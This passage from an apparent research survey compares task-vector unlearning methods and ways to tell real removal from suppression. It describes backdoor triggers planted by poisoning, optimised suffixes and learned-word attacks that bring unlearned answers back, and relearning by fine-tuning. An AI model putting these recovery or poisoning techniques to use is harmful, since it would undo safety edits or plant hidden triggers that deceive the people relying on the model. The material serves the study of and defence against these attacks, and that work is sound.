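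| Model to be edited (plain vector) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 38.5 |
| Reference model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 49.8 |

The false documents had lowered OLMo's accuracy on RESTOR to 37.6%. Using a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens older than the final base model still recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. On TOFU, using the same checkpoint made the model lose much more of what it should have kept. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation changes the weights more distinctively than invented biographies do. On both benchmarks, checkpoints a few hundred billion tokens older did about as well as the latest one, so a developer doesn't need to have saved one at exactly the right moment.

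A checkpoint already trained on the forget set works much worse. In one experiment, a 1-billion-weight Llama was trained on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text, then on TOFU again. With the rest of the procedure unchanged, vectors from the two checkpoints from before any TOFU training gave a forget quality of 0.37 and 0.64, while vectors from checkpoints trained on TOFU even once all gave less than 0.0001.

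Earlier checkpoints don't help other methods in the same way. When Rezaei and colleagues ran NPO on the base model and applied the resulting weight change to the final model, retention dropped from 0.92 to 0.53. This is probably because a checkpoint that never learned the facts has nothing to unlearn.

MSA requires the forget set, a suitable checkpoint and a record of when the model was trained on the forget set. Companies usually have checkpoints of their own models, but outsiders have them only for a few open model families, such as OLMo and Pythia. The computation grows with the size of the forget set rather than the size of the full training set.

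Tuning is a less obvious difficulty. On TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues chose the scales partly by how well the edited model agreed with the reference model, but a developer who had a reference model could use it instead of unlearning. On MUSE Books they tuned without that comparison, and MSA from the latest checkpoint still scored 65 on the retain set, close to the reference model's 67. Membership-inference attacks also detected less trace of the forget set than they did after plain subtraction.

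If the checkpoint is too old, the developer will notice that the model has lost things it should have kept. A checkpoint that has already seen the forget set is harder to spot. When the model was trained on TOFU before the web text and not again afterwards, a vector from such a checkpoint gave 0.73 for forgetting and 0.70 for retention, compared with 0.83 and 0.70 for a vector from a checkpoint that had not seen the forget set. The scores of 0.73 and 0.70 look acceptable, but forget quality was about one in a billion.

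Rezaei and colleagues did not fine-tune or quantise any model after unlearning. The training on web text came before the edit, so it doesn't show whether the forgetting lasts.

### Scaling each weight separately

Using an early checkpoint isn't enough by itself. The plain vector in Cai and colleagues' experiments also starts from a model that never saw the forget set, so their baseline amounts to MSA with no retain vector and λ fixed at 1, yet it still removed far too much.

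They traced the damage to particular weights. In a vector for two TOFU authors, they looked at the 30 largest entries and found that subtracting most of them moved the weight in the direction that raises the loss on the retain set. For other weights, the relation between the two was different. A single λ has to treat all of these weights alike, so they proposed per-parameter task arithmetic (PerTA), which gives each weight its own scale:

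θ_new = θ − W ⊙ τ, with w_i = |f_i| / (|f_i| + |r_i|)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For weight i, f_i is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and r_i is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, both measured once on the original model. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If f_i is 3 and r_i is 1, the edit applies 75% of that entry of τ. If f_i is 1 and r_i is 3, it applies 25%. A second version squares both gradients first, which changes these percentages to 90% and 10%.

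The formula ignores the signs of the gradients, so PerTA shrinks an entry of τ if the weight matters a lot to the retain set, even when subtracting that entry would lower the loss on that set.

PerTA also makes the edit smaller, since every scale lies between 0 and 1. Some of its benefit could come from subtracting less rather than from choosing the right weights. Cai and colleagues tested this by halving the entire vector. The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 1B with 20 authors to forget. Forget quality appears as a base-10 logarithm, so 0 is a perfect match with the reference model and anything below −1.3 fails the usual 0.05 test. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can reproduce exactly when given the answer's opening words.

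| Edit | Forget quality (log) | Model utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.4 | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Whole vector | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Half the vector | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −1.7 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |

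Halving the vector accounts for most of the improvement. It preserved slightly more of the retain set than either version of PerTA, but both versions came closer to the reference model on the forget set. PerTA's practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to search for a good λ. Cai and colleagues found that results with a single scale depended heavily on that choice. But every edit in the table reduced the model's extraction strength on the retain set by more than half. Dropping the smallest half of the entries and keeping the rest at full strength improved forget quality only to −8.8, so the damage came mainly from the large entries.

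On MUSE News, where the plain vector had ruined the model, PerTA with squared gradients scored 38.5 on questions about the forget set and 46.4 on questions about the retain set, compared with 32.8 and 56.0 for the reference model. Results on other models were uneven. With ten authors to forget, an 8-billion-weight Llama retained most of what it was meant to keep, but its forget quality was only −4.5. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, lost about half of its extraction strength on the retain set, and its forget quality was only −3.5.

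PerTA needs the forget set, a retain set and a copy of the original model. Measuring the gradients took about 2 minutes for the 1-billion-weight Llama. With 20 authors to forget, the whole edit took 6.9 minutes, compared with 23 for NPO with retain-set regularisation. Using a fifth of the data gave almost as good an estimate of the gradients and cut the total to about 5.3 minutes. To detect a failure, a developer should check the retain set for fluent answers that have lost their detail, since model utility can stay fairly high while extraction strength collapses.

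Cai and colleagues quantised edited models with 1 billion weights and found that this undid only a little of the forgetting from PerTA, though they don't give the number of bits. They did not test the effect of later fine-tuning.

### Combining several vectors

A task vector also depends on how the developer ran the fine-tuning. With CLIP, *NegMerge* found that settings such as the strength of data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) could shift accuracy on the forget set by up to 15 percentage points. Developers therefore usually fine-tune many copies, test each at many values of λ, and keep only the best.

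*NegMerge* uses all of them. For each weight, it averages the corresponding entries from every vector if they all have the same sign, and otherwise sets the merged entry to zero. For example, entries of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.2, while 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 become 0. The developer then subtracts the merged vector as usual. The reasoning is that changes with the same sign under every setting probably come from the forget set, while changes that flip sign probably come from the settings.

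The main experiments merged 30 vectors for each of CLIP's eight tasks. The table shows average accuracy on the tasks to forget. Within each column, accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, was nearly the same for all three edits.

| Edit | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
| Best single vector | 23.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Average of all vectors | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
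| NegMerge | 20.8 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

The gains are consistent but small. After merging, only 5–10% of the entries were nonzero. Nearly half had been zero from the start because fine-tuning left some layers frozen, but the vectors had the same sign on far more of the remaining entries than chance would predict. If signs were random, all 30 vectors would have the same sign on about one entry in 540 million.

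A further test suggests that the entries with conflicting signs also carry information about the task. CLIP's original accuracy at recognising car models was 59.6%. Subtracting only the entries whose signs agreed lowered it to 27.4%, and subtracting only the conflicting ones lowered it to 40.2%, with similar accuracy on ImageNet. The sign rule therefore keeps the more useful entries but also discards some useful ones.

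Changing the fine-tuning method made a much bigger difference. In linear task arithmetic, the developer replaces the network during fine-tuning with its linear approximation around the starting weights, so that the effects of weight changes add together. With this change, the best single vector lowered average accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 8.9%, and NegMerge lowered it to 8.0%, again with similar accuracy on ImageNet. The team could not run this method on ViT-L/14 because it required too much extra computation.

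Accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 0.0% with the linear version of NegMerge. This is further below the 10% expected from guessing than the 2.7% in the original experiments, so it too looks more like suppression than removal.

*NegMerge* also tested the removal of specific training data, using a standard image classifier and a random tenth of its training images as the forget set. This test had a reference model, which classified 94.8% of the forget set correctly because those images resembled ones it was trained on. The best single vector was closer to that figure, at 94.9%, than NegMerge, at 96.6%. But NegMerge was closer to the reference model overall, because it matched better on the remaining training images, on new images and under a membership-inference attack. Its average gap across the four measurements was 1.07 points, compared with 1.62 for the single vector.

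The method needs only the forget set, but the developer has to fine-tune between 10 and 30 models. A developer who would have trained them anyway to find the best settings saves time, because testing 20 values of λ on one merged vector takes 20 evaluations instead of 600. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few vectors. For car models, five vectors gave 30.5%, ten gave 26.6% and thirty gave 27.4%. One badly trained vector can do a lot of harm, because its disagreement is enough to remove an entry on which all the others agree. A sign of this problem is that accuracy on the forget set stays high even when the merged vector is subtracted with a large λ.

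In *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address the same sensitivity in models that handle both images and text. They found that unlearning was less effective when the models' predictions varied more from one task vector to another. Averaging the predictions of many edited models helps, but training and running that many models takes a lot of compute.

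Dong and colleagues' solution is to use all the points between a few task vectors. Two task vectors define a line segment, three define a triangle, and Q of them define a simplex, the same kind of shape with Q corners. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corner vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Subtracting the vector at each point gives a different edited model. Dong and colleagues derived a formula for the average output of infinitely many of these models, spread evenly over the simplex, so the developer doesn't have to build them one by one.

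This differs from averaging the vectors. If a model's output changed linearly with its weights, the two would give the same result, and the vector at the centre of the simplex would be enough. The method can help only to the extent that the model is nonlinear. It still requires the forget set and a few separate fine-tuning runs, and if those runs all have the same flaw, every point in the simplex will have it too.

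Both methods deal with "sensitivity to fine-tuning", which here means sensitivity to the fine-tuning the developer does to make the vector. Neither method protects the edited model against later fine-tuning. *NegMerge* reports no fine-tuning or quantisation after the edit, and Dong and colleagues claim that their method makes unlearning more effective, but not that the unlearning lasts.

### Working without the forget data

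All of these methods need access to the data that the model should forget. A developer may no longer have it, or may not know which training examples were bad. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, 2025) addresses this situation for training data with wrong labels or backdoors.

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small yellow square to some training images and label them all "cat", so that the trained model classifies any image with the square as a cat. The developer doesn't need the attacker's images, because other images with the same square and label can serve as proxy data. Fine-tuning on them strengthens the backdoor, and the developer can then subtract the resulting task vector. For wrong labels, the proxy data would be examples that the developer has mislabelled on purpose.

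Mozafari's method, CUTS, uses neither clean data nor a forget set. It recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels and nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the rest of the model. It also outperformed specialised methods under the same restriction.

This seems to conflict with the results on checkpoints. A developer who has only the corrupted model must compute the vector from it, and that worked badly on TOFU. The results may differ because a backdoor is a general rule that fine-tuning can keep strengthening with new examples, whereas a model that has memorised a biography has little more to learn from further training on it. Toxicity in GPT-2 was also a general behaviour that the model already had, and subtraction worked there too.

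Proxy data is easy to obtain, but the developer has to guess the fault correctly. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try to work it out from the model, for instance by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer to every image. Abdelraheem (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, used reverse-engineered triggers of this kind and could remove backdoors without knowing in advance that there had been an attack.

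A wrong guess about the trigger can easily go unnoticed. If the developer tests the edited model with the yellow square from the proxy data, the model will pass even if the attacker's real trigger was a different shape and still works. Proxy data also doesn't help much with removing individual facts. Nobody can write a stand-in for a person's phone number without knowing the number, and fine-tuning on other people's numbers would mostly teach the model what phone numbers look like.

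Mozafari and Abdelraheem report how well the faults disappear and how much ability remains, but neither result shows whether a backdoor would return after further fine-tuning or quantisation. This risk is greater for backdoors than for most other targets, because the attacker knows the trigger and can keep checking whether it works again.

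## Telling removal from suppression

A subtraction can suppress a behaviour without removing it. How much remains in the weights depends on how well the task vector matches the change that the forget set made. Write the trained model as

θ = θ_0 + c_f + c_r

where θ_0 stands for the weights before training, c_f for the contribution of the forget set and c_r for the contribution of all the other data. Subtracting λτ leaves θ_0 + c_r plus a remainder, c_f − λτ. If λτ equals c_f, the remainder is zero and the developer has the reference model. This is exact removal.

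In practice, τ is only an estimate of c_f. Suppose, for illustration, that their cosine similarity is 0.8. Even the best λ, which makes λτ 0.8 times as long as c_f, then leaves a remainder √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as c_f, by Pythagoras's theorem. Reducing the remainder to 10% of c_f's length would require a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

Only part of that 60% is leftover learning. The edit failed to cancel a component along c_f, equal to 36% of c_f's length. The other component is a sideways shift of 48%, which the edit introduced. A larger λ can cancel the first component completely, but the sideways shift then grows to 75%. This is one way a model can lose much else along with the target, as happened with plain subtraction on MUSE News.

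Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) point out in *Unmerge*, however, that fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together is not additive. What a model learns from one text depends on what it has already learned from others. Researchers can still make the equation true by definition if they take c_r from a reference model and call the rest c_f. But c_f then depends on the retain set too, so fine-tuning on the forget set alone may not reproduce it. It also varies between runs because reference models trained with different random seeds end up with different weights.

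Distance in the weights is also a poor guide to behaviour. Mozafari measured the angles between several weight changes. Task vectors from two different sets of proxy data pointed in similar directions, but their average had a cosine of only about −0.1 with the change from another unlearning method, which trains the model further to overwrite what it learned earlier. The cosine would be −1 if subtracting that average moved the weights in the same direction as the further training. Both edits may still have worked, because quite different changes to the weights can have similar effects on the outputs.

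### Abilities from pre-training

The equation gives a standard for success when the model learned the unwanted material from a known forget set, but it doesn't help with GPT-2's toxicity. Pre-training had already spread the ability to write toxic text through the weights θ_0, and τ came from fine-tuning on other text. The edited weights are θ_0 − λτ, so the edit adds a new change that pushes the outputs away from toxicity rather than undoing any step of the original training.

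Some of that new change may cancel what pre-training stored, and some may only counteract its effects. A driver can keep a car that pulls to the left going straight by holding the wheel to the right, but the fault is still there. The drop in GPT-2's toxic outputs would look the same in either case, so it is weak evidence of removal. The same applies to subtracting an "evil" or sycophancy vector from a chat model.

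The plain vectors in the TOFU and MUSE experiments are usually somewhere in between. The model trained on the forget set, but a τ computed from the already trained model, as in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, measures only what overfitting adds on top of c_f. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this τ also mixes knowledge of the forget set with the model's other knowledge.

### Comparing outputs with a reference model

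Several checks need no further training. The simplest is to compare the edited model's score with that of a reference model, rather than with zero. In one MUSE Books test, Rezaei and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B the start of a passage from the forget set and measured the share of the following tokens it got exactly right. The model scored 94% before unlearning, 46% after plain subtraction and 6% after RMU. The reference model, which had not trained on the forget set, scored 54%. Plain subtraction came close to that score, while RMU fell so far below it that the result is a sign that someone has tampered with the model.

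Tang and colleagues compared subtraction with a reference model in image classification. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and then removed groups of five related classes, such as trees. With the plain task vector, accuracy on the removed classes averaged 2.3%, close to the reference model's 0%. Most of the mismatch was damage to accuracy on test images, which was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for the reference model.

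Zero was the right target there only because the reference model was never trained on images of trees. In another test, the forget set was half of the images of each kind of tree, so a reference model could still learn to recognise trees from the other half. Tang and colleagues tested their own method, which uses the activations that the forget images produce in each layer to construct the vector it subtracts. It lowered accuracy on both halves alike, so the edit had acted on the concept of a tree rather than on the influence of the chosen images.

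Comparing an unlearned model's outputs with a reference model's can reveal a failed edit, but a match doesn't guarantee removal. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned classifier can give the same output as a reference model on every example and still represent the examples differently inside. That difference isn't necessarily a sign of failed removal, since doubling every number in the second-to-last layer and halving the weights that follow would also change the representation without affecting any output.

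The comparison also needs a reference model, and preferably several, because retraining gives slightly different results each time. Yong and colleagues trained ten. Developers usually have no reference model for an ability that came from pre-training.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can detect traces of training data that don't show in the model's answers. One attack on language models, Min-K%, takes the tokens in a passage to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. Text the model was trained on tends to have fewer very unlikely tokens, so its average tends to be higher. The attack's score is the chance that a random passage from the forget set has a higher average than a random passage from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 is perfect separation.

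Rezaei and colleagues ran this attack and a newer version, Min-K%++, on OLMo 2 7B after unlearning on MUSE Books. In the MSA rows, the vector comes from an earlier checkpoint.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain task vector | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MSA, latest checkpoint | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
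| NPO | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Reference model | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The plain vector seems to have removed slightly too much when judged by word-for-word recall, but very little when judged by Min-K%, where it scored 0.92 and the reference model scored 0.45. The edited model had stopped reciting the books but still gave their least likely words unusually high probabilities relative to unseen text, as would be expected if the books had been suppressed. NPO left an even clearer trace, so the problem isn't specific to subtraction. MSA from the latest checkpoint scored 0.37, which suggests that the plain vector failed because it pointed in the wrong direction.

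The gap could have other explanations. The Min-K% comparison depends on the unseen passages as well as the forgotten ones. Plain subtraction also damaged the model's knowledge of the retain set. If that damage made unseen text less likely too, the Min-K% scores of the two kinds of passage could stay far apart even after the model had lost much of the forget set.

Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the books may also have been in OLMo's pre-training data. That can't easily explain the gap, because the reference model had the same pre-training and scored only 0.45. Tuning is a bigger concern for MSA's result, because the team chose its scales using a validation score that rewarded low Min-K% values, even those below the reference model's. This makes MSA look better but doesn't explain why the plain vector scored 0.92. The plain vector's result also comes from only one model and one corpus.

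A very low score is also a failure, because an attacker who suspects unlearning can reverse the test. With the checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens, MSA scored 0.04, so guessing that the passage with the *lower* average is the forgotten one would be right 96% of the time. The forget set is then almost as easy to identify as it was before the edit.

Over-forgetting of this kind is common with other methods. When Yong and colleagues removed one class from an image classifier, a membership attack scored 26.3% on a reference model but only 4.2% and 4.9% after two of the unlearning methods. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with randomly chosen images, methods that retrain on wrong labels made the forget set easier to distinguish. The attack was 84–88% accurate on those models, compared with 63–68% on reference models.

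A score close to chance does not prove removal, since Khan and Sohel's edited Llama had one and could still answer questions about the forgotten authors. A high score can also mislead. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that one heavily unlearned model scored higher on Min-K% after some further training than it had originally, even though its accuracy on the forget set was only 2%. The further training had raised the probabilities of the forget set faster than those of the comparison text.

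### Comparing internal representations

A small change near the last layer can alter a model's answers while everything before it stays much the same. Some researchers therefore compare activations inside the model. One measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher gives two models the same inputs and records the activations of one layer in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

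CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is a table of how similar the first model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it equals 1 if both have the same pattern of similarities.

Xu and colleagues used CKA and three other measures, mainly on the language models Yi-6B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

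- PCA similarity compares the main direction in which activations vary before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift measures how far the activations have moved as a group.
- Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight.

The models had to unlearn either research abstracts and computer code or mathematics problems. The six main unlearning methods were versions of gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, so none of the results come from task-vector subtraction.

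After one unlearning request with gradient ascent, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. But its CKA similarity to the original model stayed close to 1 in every layer, and the main direction of the activations hardly changed. Xu and colleagues classify this as reversible forgetting, because brief training on the forget set restored most of the accuracy.

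They also tried 100 requests in a row and measured how far the activations moved, using the mean PCA distance across layers. At the two lower learning rates, accuracy on the forget set fell to 17% and 9%, with distances of about 10 and 12. At the highest, it fell to about zero, with a distance of 133. All three models looked ruined, but later training fully restored the first two and barely helped the third. The distance predicted which models would recover, but they tested only three settings.

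The third model also lost its accuracy on the retain set, where its activations moved almost as far as on the forget set, so it isn't an example of successful unlearning. A developer would want a large distance on the forget set and a small one on the retain set. Xu and colleagues got closer to this by changing only the most influential weights. In one run the distance was 26 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set, but accuracy on the retain set still dropped from 65.5% to 51.4%.

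Xu and colleagues' explanation could apply to subtraction too. They treat unlearning as a change to each layer's weights. The effects of small changes roughly add up and can shift the outputs while leaving the representations largely intact, but the effects of large changes across many layers compound and break the representations down. Subtraction with a small λ would then tend to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, but they didn't test this.

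A CKA close to 1 with the original model also doesn't prove that unlearning failed. A model trained on 180 of TOFU's authors probably has much the same representations as one trained on all 200, so even perfect unlearning could leave CKA near 1. It is again better to compare with reference models. Yong and colleagues did this for image classifiers that had to forget one of ten classes, but they didn't test subtraction either. The CKA values in the table are for images of the forgotten class, averaged over ten reference models.

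| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) | CKA with reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.580 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.087 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 27.6 | 0.017 |
| Another reference model | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.800 |

By accuracy, SCRUB is indistinguishable from retraining, but its internal representations are slightly further from those of the reference models than the original model's were. UNSIR's very low CKA value probably reflects damage, since that model had lost most of its other classes too. CKA can't distinguish leftover knowledge from damage. Yong and colleagues also treat a value outside the reference models' normal range as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't take a value within that range as proof of forgetting.

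*AI Engram* (2026) uses CKA to compare the edited model with both the retrained and the original model, and treats high similarity to the retrained model and low similarity to the original as ideal. But similarity to the original can be too low. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the original had a CKA of 0.580 with the reference models, so an edited model with nothing in common with the original would also be wrong.

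To test subtraction itself, Tang and colleagues measured how far apart a classifier's internal features were for tree images and for other images, and compared this with the same distance in a reference model. The two distances differed by about 22% before unlearning and by 67% after either plain subtraction or NegMerge, so both edits moved the features further from the reference model. Tang and colleagues' own method left a smaller difference of 25–32%, but this was still no improvement on the unedited model. When they trained the classifier from scratch, the difference started at 67%, and the better versions of their method reduced it to about 10%.

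### Looking for the lost answer

For facts, a developer can look for the supposedly forgotten answer. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, measured how often a model named a subject it should have forgotten and how much probability it gave the name early in its answer. After unlearning with a LoRA-based method, neither the 3-billion-weight nor the 8-billion-weight Llama model ever gave the name, but the early-probability score was 3.06 for the smaller model and 0.07 for the larger. Mahmood and colleagues call a score above 1 obfuscation and a score below 1 true erasure. That cutoff is a rule of thumb, and low probabilities don't show what the weights contain.

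In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's original answers with prompts. They started with knowledge editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. They edited Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models. On the standard test of whether an edit had worked, Llama scored 95% with PMET and 100% with AlphaEdit. But when the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama reverted to that answer in 70% of cases with PMET and 73% with AlphaEdit.

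Those percentages overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked against at least one of three editing methods. The openings also mention the old answer, so the model may partly be copying it. Testing the same prompts on a model that never learned the old fact would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

They then used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn 50 subjects, with a separate model for each. For questions that the models now refused to answer, they searched for text that brought the answer back when added to the end of the question. This worked for at least one question on 26 of the subjects. In these cases, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), mostly in the later layers, still carried the answer. Each head's output is a sum of fixed directions.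 Deleting the 10% of directions that contributed most to the answer reduced its average probability from 54% to 29%.

This is fairly direct evidence that those heads helped to produce the answer, though Xie and colleagues didn't compare it with deleting random directions. The evidence from the added text is weaker. They optimised the text to produce a known answer, so it may have supplied some of the information itself, and only the same search on a reference model could rule that out. A developer could run both searches after a task-vector subtraction without any further training. If the search on the edited model found nothing, the model might still contain the answer, because a different string might have worked.

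## Testing whether fine-tuning brings the behaviour back

In a relearning test, researchers train the edited model a little further and measure how much of the forgotten material returns. This can reveal remaining knowledge that other checks miss. Xu and colleagues studied language models whose accuracy had collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set after unlearning. Adversarial prompts, quantisation and five worked examples from the forget set did not restore the lost answers, but brief fine-tuning often did.

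The test also resembles ordinary use, since people who fine-tune a released model could restore the forgotten material without noticing.

### How to run the test

A full test needs the edited model, a reference model and several sets of fine-tuning data:

1. Split the forget set into a part for fine-tuning and a part for scoring, and check that the first part doesn't give away the answers to the second.
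2. Score both models on the held-out part, on the retain set and on a test of general ability.
3. Fine-tune both models on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and repeat the scoring every few steps.
4. Start again from the original copies with public text on the same subject, then with the retain set, then with unrelated text.

By the standard in *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues), the edited model passes if, after fine-tuning, it does no better than the reference model on the held-out forget items. The reference model may improve too, since training on some pictures of airplanes helps a classifier recognise others, so only the gap between the two models counts as recovery.

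The choice of fine-tuning data depends on whom the developer is worried about. Someone trying to recover a deleted text may already have part of it, whereas an ordinary user adapting the model will have only unrelated data. When Xu and colleagues matched the amount of fine-tuning data to the size of the forget set, the forget set restored accuracy fastest, while retain-set and unrelated data restored it more slowly. A short test on unrelated data can therefore miss knowledge that a longer one would bring back.

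Their fastest results come from fine-tuning on the whole forget set and then testing on it. That is a reasonable worst case, but a model that had never seen the material would also learn some of it this way. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points to the same problem in an earlier test, which fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then asked it questions those books answer, such as who Harry's friends are.

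These tests have no standard learning rate (the size of each training step) or number of steps. Khan and Sohel used 50 steps at a rate of 0.00002. Siddiqui and colleagues used half that rate but trained for ten passes through the retain set, which is nearly 4,000 steps if they kept the batch size from the original training. More steps don't always bring back more of the behaviour. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, recovery declined after about 40 steps, so a single measurement at the end would have understated how much of the behaviour had come back.

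General ability matters because fine-tuning can raise or lower it. A low score on the forget set doesn't show how durable the unlearning was if fine-tuning has ruined the model. If the unlearning had already done so, fine-tuning may repair the model, and some of the rise in its forget-set score will come from it producing sensible sentences again. Fine-tuning the reference model in the same way shows how high a working model scores without the forgotten knowledge.

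There is no reference model for a behaviour such as GPT-2's toxicity. The developer can instead give the original model the same fine-tuning and check whether the edited model then shows the behaviour as much as the original does. The original's score before fine-tuning isn't a fair standard, because the fine-tuning itself may lower that score, as Ilharco and colleagues' training on non-toxic comments did.

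A model can also pass the test while retaining information it was meant to forget. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that images of a forgotten class can stay clustered together in a classifier's internal features, even when the classifier no longer assigns any image to that class. The paper describes an attack that uses these clusters and needs only a few forgotten images, and it warns that a model isn't necessarily safe just because ordinary relearning fails.

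### Tests on subtracted models

Few if any studies have tested whether fine-tuning brings back behaviour removed by task-vector subtraction. The closest test is in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), which attacked image generators edited by subtraction but left their weights unchanged during the attacks.

They worked with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they fine-tuned the model on pictures in that style with an empty caption, then subtracted the task vector. The attack, Concept Inversion, uses pictures of the erased concept to learn a new "word" for it, which is a list of numbers that replaces an ordinary word in the prompt. This resembles a relearning test in which the attacker can train only the prompt.

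With a smaller λ, the model stopped producing images in Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him, but an attack using a learned word brought the style back. That attack failed when λ was larger. Prompts from another attack, Ring-A-Bell, got past seven other erasure methods but not subtraction. The larger λ made images of unrelated things worse, although leaving some layers unedited reduced the damage.

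Pham and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that allowed a more thorough search. They trained a model to draw handwritten digits from prompts of eight numbers, then removed the digit 0 from one version by fine-tuning it to draw other digits when asked for 0, and from another by subtracting a task vector. They then tried every prompt on a grid. With five possible values for each number, or 390,625 prompts, some prompts still made the fine-tuned version draw a 0 with very high probability. Subtraction made drawing a 0 much less likely on every grid they searched.

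Subtraction therefore did more than block the concept's name. The Van Gogh result also shows that a developer who chooses λ by testing only the obvious prompt can settle on too small a value. Neither experiment shows what fine-tuning would do, because an attacker who can change the weights has far more ways to bring the concept back than one who can change only the prompt.

Backdoors would be a convenient target for a proper test. Abdelraheem poisoned 3% of the training images for a CLIP classifier, and the triggers then worked in 91–100% of cases. Subtracting a vector trained on 2,000 triggered images reduced the triggers' success rate to below 2% on average for every combination of trigger and dataset, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1 to 4 points. A researcher could test whether the backdoor stays removed by fine-tuning the edited classifier on clean images and trying the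 trigger again. Training on the same images without the poison would be an easy way to make a reference model.

Other researchers had subtracted models but didn't test whether fine-tuning brought the behaviour back. In the main experiments of *Unmerge*, Tang and colleagues compare subtraction with retraining but don't fine-tune the model after the edit. Khan and Sohel left subtraction out of their fine-tuning test, though including it would have shown little because their subtracted model could still answer most questions about the authors it was supposed to forget. The relearning results below are all for other unlearning methods.

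### Fine-tuning on related text

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on one part of a forget set and tested them on another. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they chose one book and set aside every question and answer that mentioned its title. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the remaining questions and checked whether it could produce the withheld title.

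One author's books include "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked to continue a list that began with "Promise by the Seine", the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it gave "Le Petit Sultan". The model recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when the unlearning had been light, but longer unlearning made them harder to recover.

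This is strong evidence of suppression, because the titles are invented and the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. A second experiment is less convincing. Hu and colleagues unlearned text about Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned the model on the parts of that text that never mention Hermione Granger. The model could produce her name again. However, Llama 2's pre-training data almost certainly mentioned the character, so a reference model never trained on this particular text would probably produce her name too.

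Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to links between words, which gradient ascent and NPO can leave in place even as they make each word of the forget set less likely given the words before it. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never came after it. The table shows how often the pair returned, depending on how many times it had occurred in training.

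| Fine-tuning steps | Pair occurred once (%) | 3 times (%) | 5 times (%) | 7 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

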